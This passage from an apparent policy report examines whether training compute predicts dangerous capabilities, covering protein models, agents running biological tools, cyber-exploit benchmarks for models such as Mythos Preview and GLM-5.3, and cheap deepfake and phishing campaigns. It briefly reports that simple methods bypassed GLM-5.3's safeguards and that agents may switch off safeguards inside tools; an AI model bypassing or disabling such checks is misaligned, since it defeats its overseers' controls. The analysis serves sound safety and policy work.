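| RoseTTAFold | Structure predictor | at most 3.7 × 10^20 |
| ESM2, 150 million parameters | Protein language model | about 10^21 |
| AMPLIFY, 120 million parameters | Protein language model | 1.6 × 10^21 |
| AlphaFold 2, one model | Structure predictor | 2.2 to 3.7 × 10^21 |
| ESM2, 15 billion parameters | Protein language model | at least 10^22 |
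| xTrimoPGLM, 100 billion parameters | Protein language model | about 6 × 10^23 |
| ESM3, 98 billion parameters | Model of sequence, structure and function | over 10^24 |

Only the last two models in the table exceed the 10^23 FLOP threshold that a 2023 US executive order set for biological models. The table also shows that total compute indicates little about a model's capabilities unless the type of model is known. AlphaFold 2 and AMPLIFY used similar amounts of compute, but only AlphaFold 2 predicts protein structures. GPT-3 used roughly 100 times as much compute as one AlphaFold 2 model, but its training on ordinary text did not equip it to predict the positions of a protein's atoms.

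### What AlphaFold 2 has instead of scale

AlphaFold 2 gets much of the information it needs from related sequences. Most proteins have relatives in other species, with the same general shape but slightly different amino acids. Suppose two positions far apart in the chain touch when the protein folds. If a mutation puts a bulkier amino acid at one position, the protein may work only if the other has a smaller one. Across many species, the two positions therefore tend to change together. A program that lines up the related sequences can use these patterns to infer which positions are close in the folded protein.

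AlphaFold 2 searches databases for these relatives every time it makes a prediction, so its network doesn't have to store them all in its parameters. One of the databases has 2.2 billion sequences. Jumper and colleagues found that accuracy falls substantially when an alignment has fewer than about 30 sequences, and that having more than about 100 adds little. They also repeated the contest predictions without one or both of two large collections of sequences, much of them from environmental samples such as soil and seawater. Removing either collection lowered the average accuracy score by less than one point out of 100, but removing both lowered it by 6.1 points. Scores for most proteins hardly changed, while a few fell by more than 20 points.

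Training relies on protein structures determined by experiment, which laboratories had produced for around 100,000 different proteins. If each had taken one researcher six months, that would be 50,000 years of work, and a count of training operations includes none of it. DeepMind added to this data by having a first model predict the structures of about 350,000 more proteins and keeping its high-confidence predictions. These predictions made up three-quarters of the examples used to train the final model, and experimental structures made up the rest.

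The network's design also builds in geometric rules that a general-purpose network would have to learn from examples. AlphaFold 2 keeps a table with an entry for every pair of positions in the protein. If position A is close to B, and B is close to C, then A cannot be far from C. The network updates each entry using the triangles that the pair forms with other positions, so that the distances are consistent with a single shape. A second part of the network then places each amino acid in space, and the whole network runs several times to refine its answer. Jumper and colleagues credit these built-in constraints with letting the network learn far more efficiently from limited data.

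A protein language model can replace the database search for related sequences. *Deep learning for protein structure prediction and design* separates predictors that use alignments, such as AlphaFold 2 and RoseTTAFold, from those built on a language model, such as ESMFold and OmegaFold. Training the language model takes more compute, but it learns from millions of sequences some of the patterns that an alignment would show. How well this works depends on what the model learns as it gets larger, and the results are mixed.

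### How ProteinGym tests protein language models

A protein language model trains on amino acid sequences as an ordinary language model trains on text. Many of these models learn to fill in hidden positions in a sequence by assigning a probability to each possible amino acid. This training requires no information about what the protein does. Evolution has removed many sequences that don't work, so an amino acid with a low predicted probability at some position may well be harmful there.

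This makes it possible to predict the effect of a mutation from probabilities alone:

score = ln p(new amino acid) − ln p(original amino acid)

A score near zero means the model assigns the mutation about the same probability as the original, so the mutation is probably harmless. A strongly negative score predicts damage. ProteinGym tests such predictions against a public collection of laboratory experiments. In each experiment, researchers made many variants of one protein and measured a property such as stability, activity or how well cells grew with each variant. The benchmark compares the model's ranking of the variants with the ranking measured in the laboratory. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

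In several families of protein language models, performance on this test levels off near 1 billion parameters and falls above about 5 billion. In *Understanding Language Model Scaling on Protein Fitness Prediction*, Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026) try to explain the decline. The ESM2 models with 650 million and 3 billion parameters beat the one with 15 billion. The 3-billion-parameter xTrimoPGLM beats the versions with 10 and 100 billion, and the ProGen3 models with 1 and 3 billion beat those with 10 and 46 billion.

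Small models that use other information do better still. ProSST, which combines a protein's sequence with its shape, led the ProteinGym leaderboard and worked best with about 110 million parameters. Valence Labs' *Tackling protein language model training* describes a plain protein language model from the biotechnology company Genentech that predicted mutation effects about as well as a 3-billion-parameter ESM model. The Genentech model trained for 24 GPU-hours, and the ESM model used over 15,000 times as many. GPU-hours are only a rough guide to FLOP because chips differ in speed, but that difference could hardly explain such a large gap.

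### Why larger models rank mutations worse

Training loss falls as protein models grow. Cheng, Chen and colleagues (*Training Compute-Optimal Protein Language Models*, 2024) trained over 300 models with up to 10.7 billion parameters and fitted scaling laws to their loss. Repeating the same sequences brought diminishing returns or overfitting, which they eased by adding more varied sequences from environmental samples. Serrano, Ciudad and Molina (*Are Protein Language Models Compute Optimal?*, 2024) also found that returns diminished with size and that the training loss eventually levelled off. On ProteinGym, however, scores stop improving even when the loss continues to fall.

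Hou and colleagues attribute this to how a model reaches a low loss. The probabilities of all 20 amino acids at a position must add up to 1, so the more probability a model assigns to the amino acid actually there, the less remains for the other 19. A model that is almost certain about every position therefore scores every mutation as harmful.

Suppose, for example, that a protein has a sensitive position, where almost any change does damage, and a tolerant one, where most changes are harmless. The table gives the score of a mutation whose new amino acid gets an equal share of the remaining probability.

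| Model | Probability of the original: sensitive / tolerant | Mutation score: sensitive / tolerant | Gap between scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too uncertain | 0.07 / 0.06 | −0.4 / −0.2 | 0.2 |
| Moderate | 0.90 / 0.20 | −5.1 / −1.6 | 3.6 |
| Too certain | 0.99 / 0.98 | −7.5 / −6.8 | 0.7 |

All three models rank the two mutations correctly. But real scores also contain errors, which can easily exceed a gap of 0.2 or 0.7.

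Hou and colleagues found this pattern in PTEN, a human protein in which mutations can contribute to cancer. Laboratory tests show that about 20 per cent of its mutations are damaging. The ESM2 model with 150 million parameters reproduced the split between harmless and damaging mutations, and its scores correlated at 0.55 with measurements of cell growth. The smallest model, with 8 million parameters, gave most mutations scores near zero, while the largest, with 15 billion, gave almost every original amino acid a probability close to 1. Both models' scores correlated with cell growth at below 0.3. The best model for this protein was trained with about 10^21 FLOP, at most a tenth as much as the largest.

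The same curve appeared across 154 ProteinGym experiments, with performance peaking when the model's typical probability for the original amino acids was about 0.3. For proteins in the best range, ESM2 models of all sizes did about equally well. Medium-sized models performed best overall because more proteins fell within that range for them.

Size harms only part of a model's ability to rank mutations. A model has to judge both which positions are sensitive and which replacements suit a given position, and Hou and colleagues tested these abilities separately. Models were best at judging which positions are sensitive when they gave the original a moderate probability, and they kept getting better at choosing between replacements as that probability rose. However, no model on ProteinGym had an average correlation above 0.3 at choosing between replacements, so most of the models' success came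 from finding the sensitive positions, which is the ability that overconfidence damages.

EVE, which trains a separate small model on the relatives of each protein, doesn't have this problem. An average of 12.8 of the 19 possible mutations were damaging at the positions where EVE's confidence in the original amino acid was highest, compared with 1.6 where it was lowest. For the largest ESM2 model, the averages were 9.0 and 3.9, so its confidence was a much weaker sign that mutations at a position would be damaging.

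Chance also affects the large general models, so two models with the same training compute can differ in how well they handle a particular protein. Hou and colleagues compared five models with the same design and training data that differed only in random choices, such as the order of the data. For about a tenth of the proteins, the models disagreed substantially about how likely the sequence was. For one protein, the typical probability of the original amino acids was about 0.33 in one model and 0.10 in another.

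The explanation is better supported for some models than for others. Hou and colleagues compared existing models, so they couldn't vary size alone. The curve was also less pronounced in ProGen3, which processes a sequence in one direction and never uses both sides of a position at once. Something else may contribute to the decline there. For ESM2, though, the evidence is consistent and suggests that the decline comes from how the test uses the model's probabilities. A larger model may still contain more useful information that another method could extract.

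### Where larger protein models do better

The largest version of ProGen3 has 46 billion parameters and was trained on 1.5 trillion amino acid tokens. At the usual estimate of six FLOP per parameter per token, its training would take at most 4.1 × 10^23 FLOP. The true figure is lower because the model uses only some of its parameters for each token. On the standard ProteinGym test, this version does worse than the one with 3 billion parameters.

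The biotechnology company Profluent developed ProGen3 to generate new proteins. In *Scaling Unlocks Broader Generation and Deeper Functional Understanding of Proteins*, Bhatnagar, Jain and colleagues (2025) generated new sequences with models of different sizes and tested them in the laboratory. The larger models produced viable proteins from a much wider range of families, probably because a small model can learn the rules of the most common families but has less room for the thousands of rare ones. Ranking mutations in one protein, by contrast, requires only the rules of that protein's family.

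Larger ProGen3 models also gained more from further training on laboratory measurements. They then predicted the effects of mutations better than smaller models given the same training, which reversed the earlier ranking by size. Hou and colleagues expected this result, because a model that learns from measurements can predict the effect of a mutation directly, without comparing two probabilities that must share a fixed total. Fortune (2025) reports that the larger models also learned faster to suggest proteins with a desired property, such as stability or tight binding to a target.

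These results come from the company that built the models and cover only one model family. But they include laboratory tests of the generated proteins, which are harder to dismiss than a score on a public benchmark.

*Reverse Distillation* (Catrina, Bepler and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to get gains from size without such a large change in training. The method combines the lists of numbers that a smaller and a larger model use internally to represent a protein. It keeps the smaller model's list as the first part and appends only the information from the larger model that the smaller one lacks. The idea is that a small model has room only for the features that many proteins share, while in a large model those features can get mixed up with more specialised ones.

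With this method, larger ESM2 models consistently outperformed smaller ones, and the 15-billion-parameter version did best on ProteinGym. The larger models evidently contained useful information that the usual methods failed to extract. Training compute is therefore a better guide to what a model could do when used skilfully than the decline on ProteinGym suggests. Fine-tuning had a similar effect on general-purpose language models.

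### More sequences or more measurements

A developer can also train a model of the same size on more data. In *Scaling and Data Saturation in Protein Language Models*, Spinner, DeBenedictis and Hudson (2025) tested 14 versions of AMPLIFY on 213 ProteinGym experiments. Each version was trained on a different year's copy of a public sequence database, from 2011 to 2024. Performance improved over the whole period but fell between 2018 and 2021, even though the database gained another billion sequences.

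New sequences helped most with proteins that already had many known relatives. For proteins with few relatives, the trend was weak or downward. Spinner and colleagues conclude that the models have not yet run out of useful data. That may be right, but each version was trained only once, so some of the ups and downs may be due to chance. Hou and colleagues' comparison of five near-identical models shows how much chance can affect results.

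Adding laboratory measurements brought larger gains. In its best year, AMPLIFY had an average correlation of 0.38 with the experiments. Spinner and colleagues then trained a simple statistical model on AMPLIFY's internal representations and some of the laboratory results. With 10 per cent of the results, the correlation rose to 0.52, and with 80 per cent it reached about 0.675.

These figures are somewhat inflated. The split between training and test examples was random, so different mutations at the same position could appear in both. A predictor given only the amino acid at each position, and nothing from AMPLIFY, did better than AMPLIFY until there were many training examples. When the team used different positions for training and testing, the simple predictor's score fell almost to zero. Some of the gain therefore came from memorising which positions were sensitive to mutation.

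For one bacterial enzyme, the results of a single experiment improved AMPLIFY's predictions about as much as roughly nine years of new sequences did. Without laboratory data, the correlation between AMPLIFY's predictions and the results of four experiments on the enzyme rose from about 0.25 with the earliest database to more than 0.6 with the latest. Training on the results of one experiment gave a correlation of about 0.6 with the others, whichever year's database AMPLIFY had used. The sequence-only versions did not reach that level until about 2020. The comparison favours experiments, however, because all four covered nearly the same mutations.

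The supply of data limits how far developers can usefully increase compute. Epoch AI estimated the world's stock of known protein sequences at about 7 billion, or 1.4 trillion tokens at an average length of 200 amino acids. That is less than a tenth of the text used for the 70-billion-parameter example model in the opening section. The number of experimentally solved structures was growing by only 6.5 per cent a year. Companies can also collect measurements that nobody else has. *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (Teran, 2026), a review for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, notes that Isomorphic Labs attributed large gains in its drug-design system to private data and methods. An outsider therefore could not judge that system's capabilities from its training compute alone.

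Genome models, which train on DNA, have similar trouble matching specialised tools. Teran cites a November 2025 comparison in which general DNA models were worse than specialised ones at predicting gene activity and finding mutations that change it. Fine-tuning might close the gap. Two large genome models, Evo and Evo 2, ranked near the bottom of the ProteinGym leaderboard, even though DNA contains the instructions for making proteins. Models of both kinds also do poorly on cases that differ greatly from their training data.

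### Which biological tasks follow compute

Training compute is most useful as a proxy for capability when a task resembles the model's training or when the model can learn from measurements. A protein language model trained with more compute will usually be better at filling in missing amino acids, generating sequences for a wide range of protein families and learning from laboratory results. It may be worse at ranking mutations from its probabilities alone. A compute threshold for protein models would therefore tend to identify the models that can generate the widest range of proteins, but could miss the best tools for improving a particular protein.

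The accuracy of protein structure prediction follows training compute only within one type of model. Hou and colleagues note that larger protein language models are better at modelling structure. But AlphaFold 2 got its accuracy from alignments, solved structures and a suitable design, so comparing its training compute with a language model's is a poor guide to which is more accurate.

Epoch AI found that the largest protein language models used about ten times as much training compute as the largest specialised models. Growth in compute has slowed in both groups. The leading protein language models have increased their training compute 3.7-fold a year since 2021. The leading specialised models have increased theirs about 2.2-fold a year since 2022, although the data are consistent with any rate from 1.1-fold to 7.4-fold. Weak returns from size may be one reason for the slowdown, but limited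 budgets and scarce data could have the same effect.

### General-purpose agents that operate biological tools

The comparison so far assumes that a person chooses and runs the specialised model. The user needs the skill to choose a suitable tool, format the input, fix software errors and judge whether the output makes sense. General-purpose models can increasingly do this work as agents, which plan a task, use other software and act on the results.

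Biologists already use both general-purpose and specialised AI. In an October 2026 analysis by Epoch AI, 17 per cent of biology preprints acknowledged the use of a language model, nearly as many as acknowledged specialised tools such as AlphaFold. Some of those researchers may only have used a chatbot to edit their prose, so the figure doesn't measure how often agents run the specialised tools.

More direct evidence comes from a June 2026 assessment by the research organisation RAND, in which agents could already select and operate several biological tools at a basic level, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026). Teran reports that coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex have made the software behind such tools easier to use than dedicated scientific agents did in mid-2025. In April 2026 OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind, a model for biology and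 drug discovery, with a plug-in that connects to more than 50 scientific tools and data sources.

A language model and a specialised model can together do things that neither can do alone. A language model that cannot predict a protein's shape can run AlphaFold 2, which takes about a minute on one GPU for a medium-sized protein once the search for related sequences is complete. AlphaFold 2 cannot read a research paper, choose a protein to study or decide what to try next, but an agent that uses both models can carry out a series of such steps. Neither model's training compute reflects this ability. AlphaProof Nexus works on the same principle in mathematics.

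Adding the two totals together doesn't solve the problem. If a general-purpose model used as much training compute as GPT-4, adding the compute of a model like AlphaFold 2 would raise the total by less than 0.02 per cent, even though the agent could now predict protein structures. Epoch AI's database adds the compute of an existing model when a developer builds it into a new one. But an agent can call a tool that runs on someone else's computer, and its user can connect new tools long after training has ended.

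Agents may also weaken controls on the tools themselves. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include leading AI developers, warns that agents may be able to reproduce parts of a restricted tool from published papers and open software, or restore abilities that a developer removed by filtering the training data. This is more plausible because many specialised models need little compute, which would be a small obstacle for anyone with the necessary data and skill. The Forum also cites experiments suggesting that safeguards inside a single tool are not enough, since an agent may bypass them or switch them off.

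Much of this warning is about what could happen. The Forum calls its brief preliminary and bases it partly on discussions with experts, including some from its own member companies. According to Teran, recent studies have found mixed results on whether language models help novices with laboratory work. Physical work also remains a bottleneck. In a project with the company Ginkgo Bioworks, GPT-5 designed and ran 36,000 experiments in an automated laboratory, but Teran's experts said such laboratories could automate only particular procedures and lacked a human researcher's flexibility.

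The Forum recommends evaluating agents together with biological tools, because testing each separately can miss what they do in combination. These tests would have to be repeated as new tools appear, even if the general-purpose model stayed the same. The Forum also recommends monitoring the agent's use of tools and code, since a harmful project might show up only across many steps.

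## Cyber-attack skill in general-purpose models

A general-purpose agent can attack software without any specialised model, whereas it needs AlphaFold 2 or a similar tool to predict a protein's shape. Programs are text, and a language model that can write and debug code already has much of the knowledge an attacker needs. Cyber-attack skill is therefore a good case for testing whether a dangerous skill rises with general ability, and so roughly with compute, or whether a developer can produce it with little compute by training for it alone.

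### Tests of cyber skill

An attacker first has to find a vulnerability, a flaw in a program that someone could misuse. They then have to develop an exploit, code that uses the flaw to do something the program's owner never authorised. A model can be good at finding vulnerabilities but poor at developing exploits.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested both skills since 2023, first with chat questions and then with capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model breaks into a practice system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. It now also uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an attack takes many linked steps. Other tests use real software flaws that developers have already fixed. In CyberGym, the model must trigger each of 1,507 flaws from a description. ExploitGym has 898 flaws and requires a working exploit for each.

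A program can score most of these tasks, much as Lean checks a proof. In CyberGym, for example, the model has to crash the flawed version of a program without crashing the repaired one. Developers can use the same kind of feedback for reinforcement learning, so narrow training might work as well here as it did in mathematics.

Leading models now solve nearly everything in the older tests. Simulated networks are harder, but models have improved quickly on them. On one that imitates a company's systems, the strongest publicly available models barely got started at first, yet a year and a half later they could carry out over half of the attack, according to a report by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre cited in *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). The Centre also found that the models' attacks tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. A high score on a network without active defenders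 may therefore overstate what a model could do against a well-run company.

### The Cyber ECI

Epoch AI combines about fifteen tests into the Cyber ECI, a cybersecurity version of its general capabilities index. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, 2026) explains that most of the tests measure how well a model builds exploits. Epoch AI adjusts the scores for impossible tasks. It treats 65 per cent as the maximum on ExploitGym because the test's creators estimate that only 60 to 70 per cent of the flaws allow the required attack.

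Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the best open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) was six to seven months behind the best closed models in October 2026. That model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored 160 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had scored 157 in March and GPT-5.5 had scored 162 in April. The leaders, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, both scored 171.

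AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports a similar lag from the institute's own tests. The lag seems to be shorter for general ability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the average at four months for early 2026, and Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind on 3 December.

| Source | Skill | Open-weight models | Lag |
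|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Cyber | Leading models, most of 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI | Cyber | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | General | Leading models, January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Raschka | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months |

If cyber skill followed general ability, the two lags should be about equal. The extra two or three months may mean closed developers have a particular advantage in cyber skill, but the estimates cover different models and dates, and some Cyber ECI scores are based on only a few tests. Kimi K3's overall cyber score in a joint British and American government assessment was based on a single test.

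Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra share first place on both indexes, with 169 points each on the general one. Two models are too few to establish a correlation, and a proper comparison with training compute would need figures that the leading developers don't publish. The effect of release date would also be hard to separate from that of compute, as Zhu found for general ability. The case for a link between cyber skill and compute is therefore indirect. General ability rises with compute to some extent, and cyber skill seems to rise with general ability.

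### The jump with Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not make it generally available, largely because of its cyber skill. It offered the model to organisations that maintain important software, for defensive work only, in a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) bases this decision on tests in which the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help.

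The model's predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, was released only two months earlier. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) compares the two models on ExploitGym and on ExploitBench, a set of 41 flaws in the engine that runs web-page code in the Chrome browser. The table also includes CyberGym scores from the system card.

| Test | What counts as success | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
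|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Triggering a known flaw | 67% | 83% |
| ExploitGym | Running unauthorised code through a known flaw | 15 of 898 | 157 of 898 |
| ExploitBench | Reaching the highest of five levels of control | 0 of 41 | 21 of 41 |

All the models tested on ExploitBench could trigger the flaws, but very few could get far in exploiting them, so the jump was mainly in building exploits. On the Cyber ECI, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of 3 to 13 months. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a version of the model also became the first to complete both of AISI's simulated networks. It completed one network in six of ten attempts and the other in three of ten.

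Sceptics pointed out that GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos Preview on several tests. Epoch AI attributes this partly to tests that were too easy to separate the two models and partly to a mix-up between versions of Mythos Preview. Some testers had used an early internal snapshot, which was close to GPT-5.5, while the version that Glasswing partners received in April was much stronger. These two versions were snapshots of the same model, so most of their training compute was probably the same, and a compute total would have been a poor guide to the difference between them.

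Anthropic said that it had not explicitly trained the model for these skills, and that they resulted from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. The article *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* states that Anthropic did not train the model on security-related tasks. This is a stronger claim, because a developer can include security problems in a large collection of programming tasks without intending to teach hacking. The training data also included public web text, much of which discusses software flaws.

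Other evidence supports the general explanation, because general ability accelerated along with cyber skill. On Anthropic's version of the general index, progress leading up to Mythos Preview was between 1.9 and 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where the team split the trend. The range is wide partly because few tests were hard enough for the model.

Z.ai had a similar experience with GLM-5.3. Under a heading about "emergent" cyber capability, its model card describes skills that developed faster than the company expected, as Cornelißen (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3*. The ExploitGym total rose from 29 for GLM-5.2 to 105 for GLM-5.3, within the same two-hour limit. The score on Terminal Bench 3.0, a test of general command-line work, rose from 4.6 to 28.3. These are the company's own figures, but they again show cyber skill and general coding ability rising together.

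None of this establishes how much of either jump came from compute. Anthropic credits the gains it could identify to advances by human researchers rather than to help from AI models, which doesn't rule out a contribution from extra compute. It withholds the details as sensitive, and its description of the model's training gives no compute total. If better methods produced most of the gains, Mythos Preview is a case where a dangerous skill rose with general ability while training compute grew less than either.

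Restricting Mythos Preview gave defenders limited extra time. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., Anthropic, 2026) describes GLM-5.3, which became available for download in late August, as another model that can build complete exploits on its own. Simple methods got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of Anthropic's simulated tests. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, GLM-5.3's developer, but the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also rated GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

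### Removing hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Anthropic's explanation would be easier to judge if a developer trained the same model with and without security material and compared the results. Moonshot did something close to this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026.

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as the company's earlier Kimi K3 with much more post-training, mostly reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task. During this training, the model's ability to find and exploit flaws rose steadily. According to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), the company traced the rise to security content in the general data for mid-training (a stage between pre-training and reinforcement learning) and to a number of security problems among the reinforcement-learning tasks. Moonshot removed both from the training of the version it planned to release and kept the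 general coding tasks.

It then ran an in-house test on recently disclosed flaws in real software, giving each model three attempts per task. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports the scores in the second column below. The third column is an inference, based on the fact that all four scores match whole numbers of tasks if the test has 21 tasks or a multiple of 21.

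| Model | Score | Tasks solved, if there are 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% | 17 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | 18 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, with security data | 90.5% | 19 |

The result initially appears to strongly favour general ability. Post-training with security data added 57 points to K3's score, and post-training without it added 48, more than four-fifths as much. One would expect this if exploiting a flaw mostly requires skills that ordinary programming also teaches, such as following what a large program does and persisting through many failed attempts.

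The effect of the security data looks larger when measured by failures, because removing the data doubled the share of unsolved tasks, from 9.5 to 19 per cent. On the log-odds scale used earlier for exam scores, the security data accounts for 27 per cent of the gain instead of 17. A model that already solves nine tasks in ten has little room to improve with extra security training, so a harder test might have shown a larger effect.

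The small number of tasks is a more serious problem. If there are only 21, the model completed two fewer after the security data was removed, and chance could easily produce that difference between two equally skilled models. The ten-task gap between K3 and the released model is much less likely to be due to chance. The comparison is therefore fairly good evidence that the later training made the model better at exploiting flaws, but weak evidence about the effect of removing the security data.

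The cuts also left some security knowledge in place, because they covered only mid-training and reinforcement learning. Both versions started from K3, whose pre-training text presumably included material on software flaws. Filters also miss some material, and security tasks overlap with ordinary exercises in fixing programs that crash. A model with no security material at any stage might have scored far below 81 per cent. To test this, Moonshot would have had to repeat the pre-training, at great expense, and preferably train several models of each kind to measure how much scores vary by chance.

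K3 and its successor, K3.1 Pro, had the same pre-training, but one solved a third of the tasks and the other four-fifths. Counting only pre-training compute, as Heim and Koessler prefer, would give both models the same total. Counting all training compute would give K3.1 Pro a higher total, but Moonshot has not published the figures needed to calculate the difference.

### Small models and the search for flaws

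Epoch AI notes that the startup AISLE reported that some small open models recognised several of the flaws Anthropic had used to showcase Mythos Preview, a much larger model. Recognising such flaws therefore needs very little training compute, but it is only part of the task.

Recognising a flaw in selected code is much easier than finding it unaided in a whole system, because whoever selected the code has already done most of the search. False alarms also make a full search difficult, and a model shown only the right passage has few chances to raise one. Suppose a program has 10,000 sections of code, ten of them flawed, and a small model recognises 90 per cent of flawed sections but wrongly flags 5 per cent of sound ones. It would find nine of the ten flaws whether it was given only the flawed sections or the whole program. On the whole program, however, it would also raise about 500 false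 alarms, so fewer than one warning in fifty would be real.

A model that can build exploits can confirm that a suspected flaw is real by producing a working exploit for it. Epoch AI thinks this partly explains why users of Mythos Preview reported few false positives. Skill at exploit development, where strong and weak models differ most, therefore also makes a model more useful for finding flaws.

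Even so, it is unclear whether Mythos Preview is better than older models at finding flaws. The maintainers of curl, a widely used and heavily checked program for transferring data, had already run other AI tools on their code. Mythos Preview then found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no sign that it was better than the earlier tools. This is consistent with older models already being good at finding flaws, but curl may have had few left. At 21 large organisations, reports of serious flaws in May 2026 were 262 per cent above the 2025 level. But Project Glasswing provided up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos Preview, and older models might also have found many of these flaws with that much inference compute. No public test both compares how well models find flaws in source code on a fixed budget and leaves the leading models much room to improve.

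Training small models specifically for security has produced mixed results. In *Cyber-Zero* (2025), such training nearly quadrupled a 14-billion-parameter model's success rate on a set of capture-the-flag challenges, from 2.0 to 7.7 per cent. The trained model still fell far short of QUEEN's success in chess.

A year later, *CyberFactory* (2026) reported a stronger result. Its open-weight model, OpenAegis, trained on records of a teacher model's automatically verified successes, a form of distillation. OpenAegis triggered 58 per cent of the flaws in CyberGym on the first attempt within an hour. Opus 4.6 had scored 67 per cent that February, though not necessarily under the same time limit. Specialised training can bring an open-weight model fairly close to a recent frontier model at triggering flaws that someone else has found and described.

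A high CyberGym score, however, is weak evidence of skill at exploit development. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 per cent, slightly above Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but remained behind both at exploiting flaws. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) also notes that the model did less well on other security and coding tests. A compute threshold would miss much of the ability to find flaws, because models well below the frontier can already recognise or trigger many of them. It seems to suit exploit development better, since reliable exploit development appeared first in a frontier model and the open-weight models that followed were large general-purpose systems.

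Once such a model is available to download, it is cheap to use. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had produced working exploits for six releases of the Firefox browser, for roughly $1,000 each. The exploits used flaws that Firefox's developers had already identified.

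## Deepfakes, voice cloning and drone guidance at low compute

Voice cloning and portrait faking are narrow tasks, and a better model adds little once the result is good enough. A cloned voice only has to fool one listener for a few minutes, and a fake portrait only has to pass at a glance. Harms from tasks like these should be the most likely to come from models far below a compute threshold, whereas building a working browser exploit still takes a large general-purpose model. Developers have also put less compute into models that handle only images. Epoch AI notes that the largest vision and language models used similar amounts of training compute before 2020, but that standalone vision models have used less since then.

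### Simulated campaigns on small models

Puri (2026), a researcher at RAND, argues in *Small models, big threats* that rules built around large models leave a serious gap. Puri first examined over 5,000 open language models on Hugging Face's leaderboard, averaging each model's scores on six tests. Among models averaging at least 35 per cent, the size that a quarter of them did not exceed fell about tenfold in a year. The best model averaged only 52 per cent, so the trend concerns models of modest ability, and some developers may have tuned their models to the tests.

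Puri then estimated the compute that one attacker would need to run four campaigns, each based on real events:

| Campaign | Historical case | Simulated workload |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing | A 2015 fraud that cost the network company Ubiquiti over $46 million | 2,500 to 25,000 emails in 15 to 30 days |
| Disinformation | 13,000 automated accounts that posted about 65,000 tweets around the Brexit referendum | 50,000 to 100,000 posts in 15 to 30 days |
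| Voice-cloning fraud | Phone scams that imitate a relative or friend | A spoken reply within 1 to 2 seconds |
| Sexual deepfakes | DeepNude, a 2019 program that produced fake nude pictures | 75,000 to 150,000 images in 50 to 100 days |

Puri based the estimates on measurements of the operations and memory traffic that common open models needed on an Nvidia V100, the predecessor of the A100. The simulation combined these measurements repeatedly, varying the message length, image size and other settings, with language models of 2 to 30 billion parameters. Puri then widened each range by a factor of ten at both ends. Ten V100s, which cost thousands of dollars second-hand, would provide more compute than the upper estimate for any campaign.

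A rough calculation supports this for the disinformation campaign. At 50 to 100 tokens per post and 2 FLOP per parameter per token, generating the posts takes between 10^16 and 6 × 10^17 FLOP. An A100 at peak speed would finish the larger job in about half an hour. Chips run well below peak speed when generating text, but the attacker has at least two weeks to generate the posts.

The simulation leaves out fine-tuning, which some attackers would need to imitate a particular person. This omission matters little for images, because fine-tuning an image model can take little compute. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) identifies almost 35,000 downloadable image-model variants made to depict real people, 96 per cent of them targeting women. Making a variant can take only minutes on a consumer-grade computer.

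Video is a more serious omission. In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) generated five-second clips with three open models on an Nvidia H200, a data-centre chip much newer than the V100. Each clip took between 3 and 33 minutes, so a minute of video would take between 36 minutes and almost seven hours. Puri's conclusion about cheap hardware therefore applies to text, still images and sound, but less clearly to video.

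The simulation also doesn't show that small models would succeed at these campaigns, as Puri acknowledges. The Ubiquiti fraud and the Brexit accounts both predate modern language models, so a lack of compute did not hold those attackers back. In the simulated phishing campaign, the attacker already has access to the company's email accounts. A small model can write the messages, but an attacker still needs that access, and posting 65,000 messages doesn't guarantee that anyone changes their mind.

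### How well people spot fakes

Puri cites several tests on people as evidence that small models are good enough to deceive. Bray, Johnson and Kleinberg (2022), in *Testing Human Ability To Detect "Deepfake" Images of Human Faces*, showed 280 people real faces and faces generated by StyleGAN2, an image generator with under a billion parameters. Participants were right 62 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing. Their confidence was high whether or not they were right.

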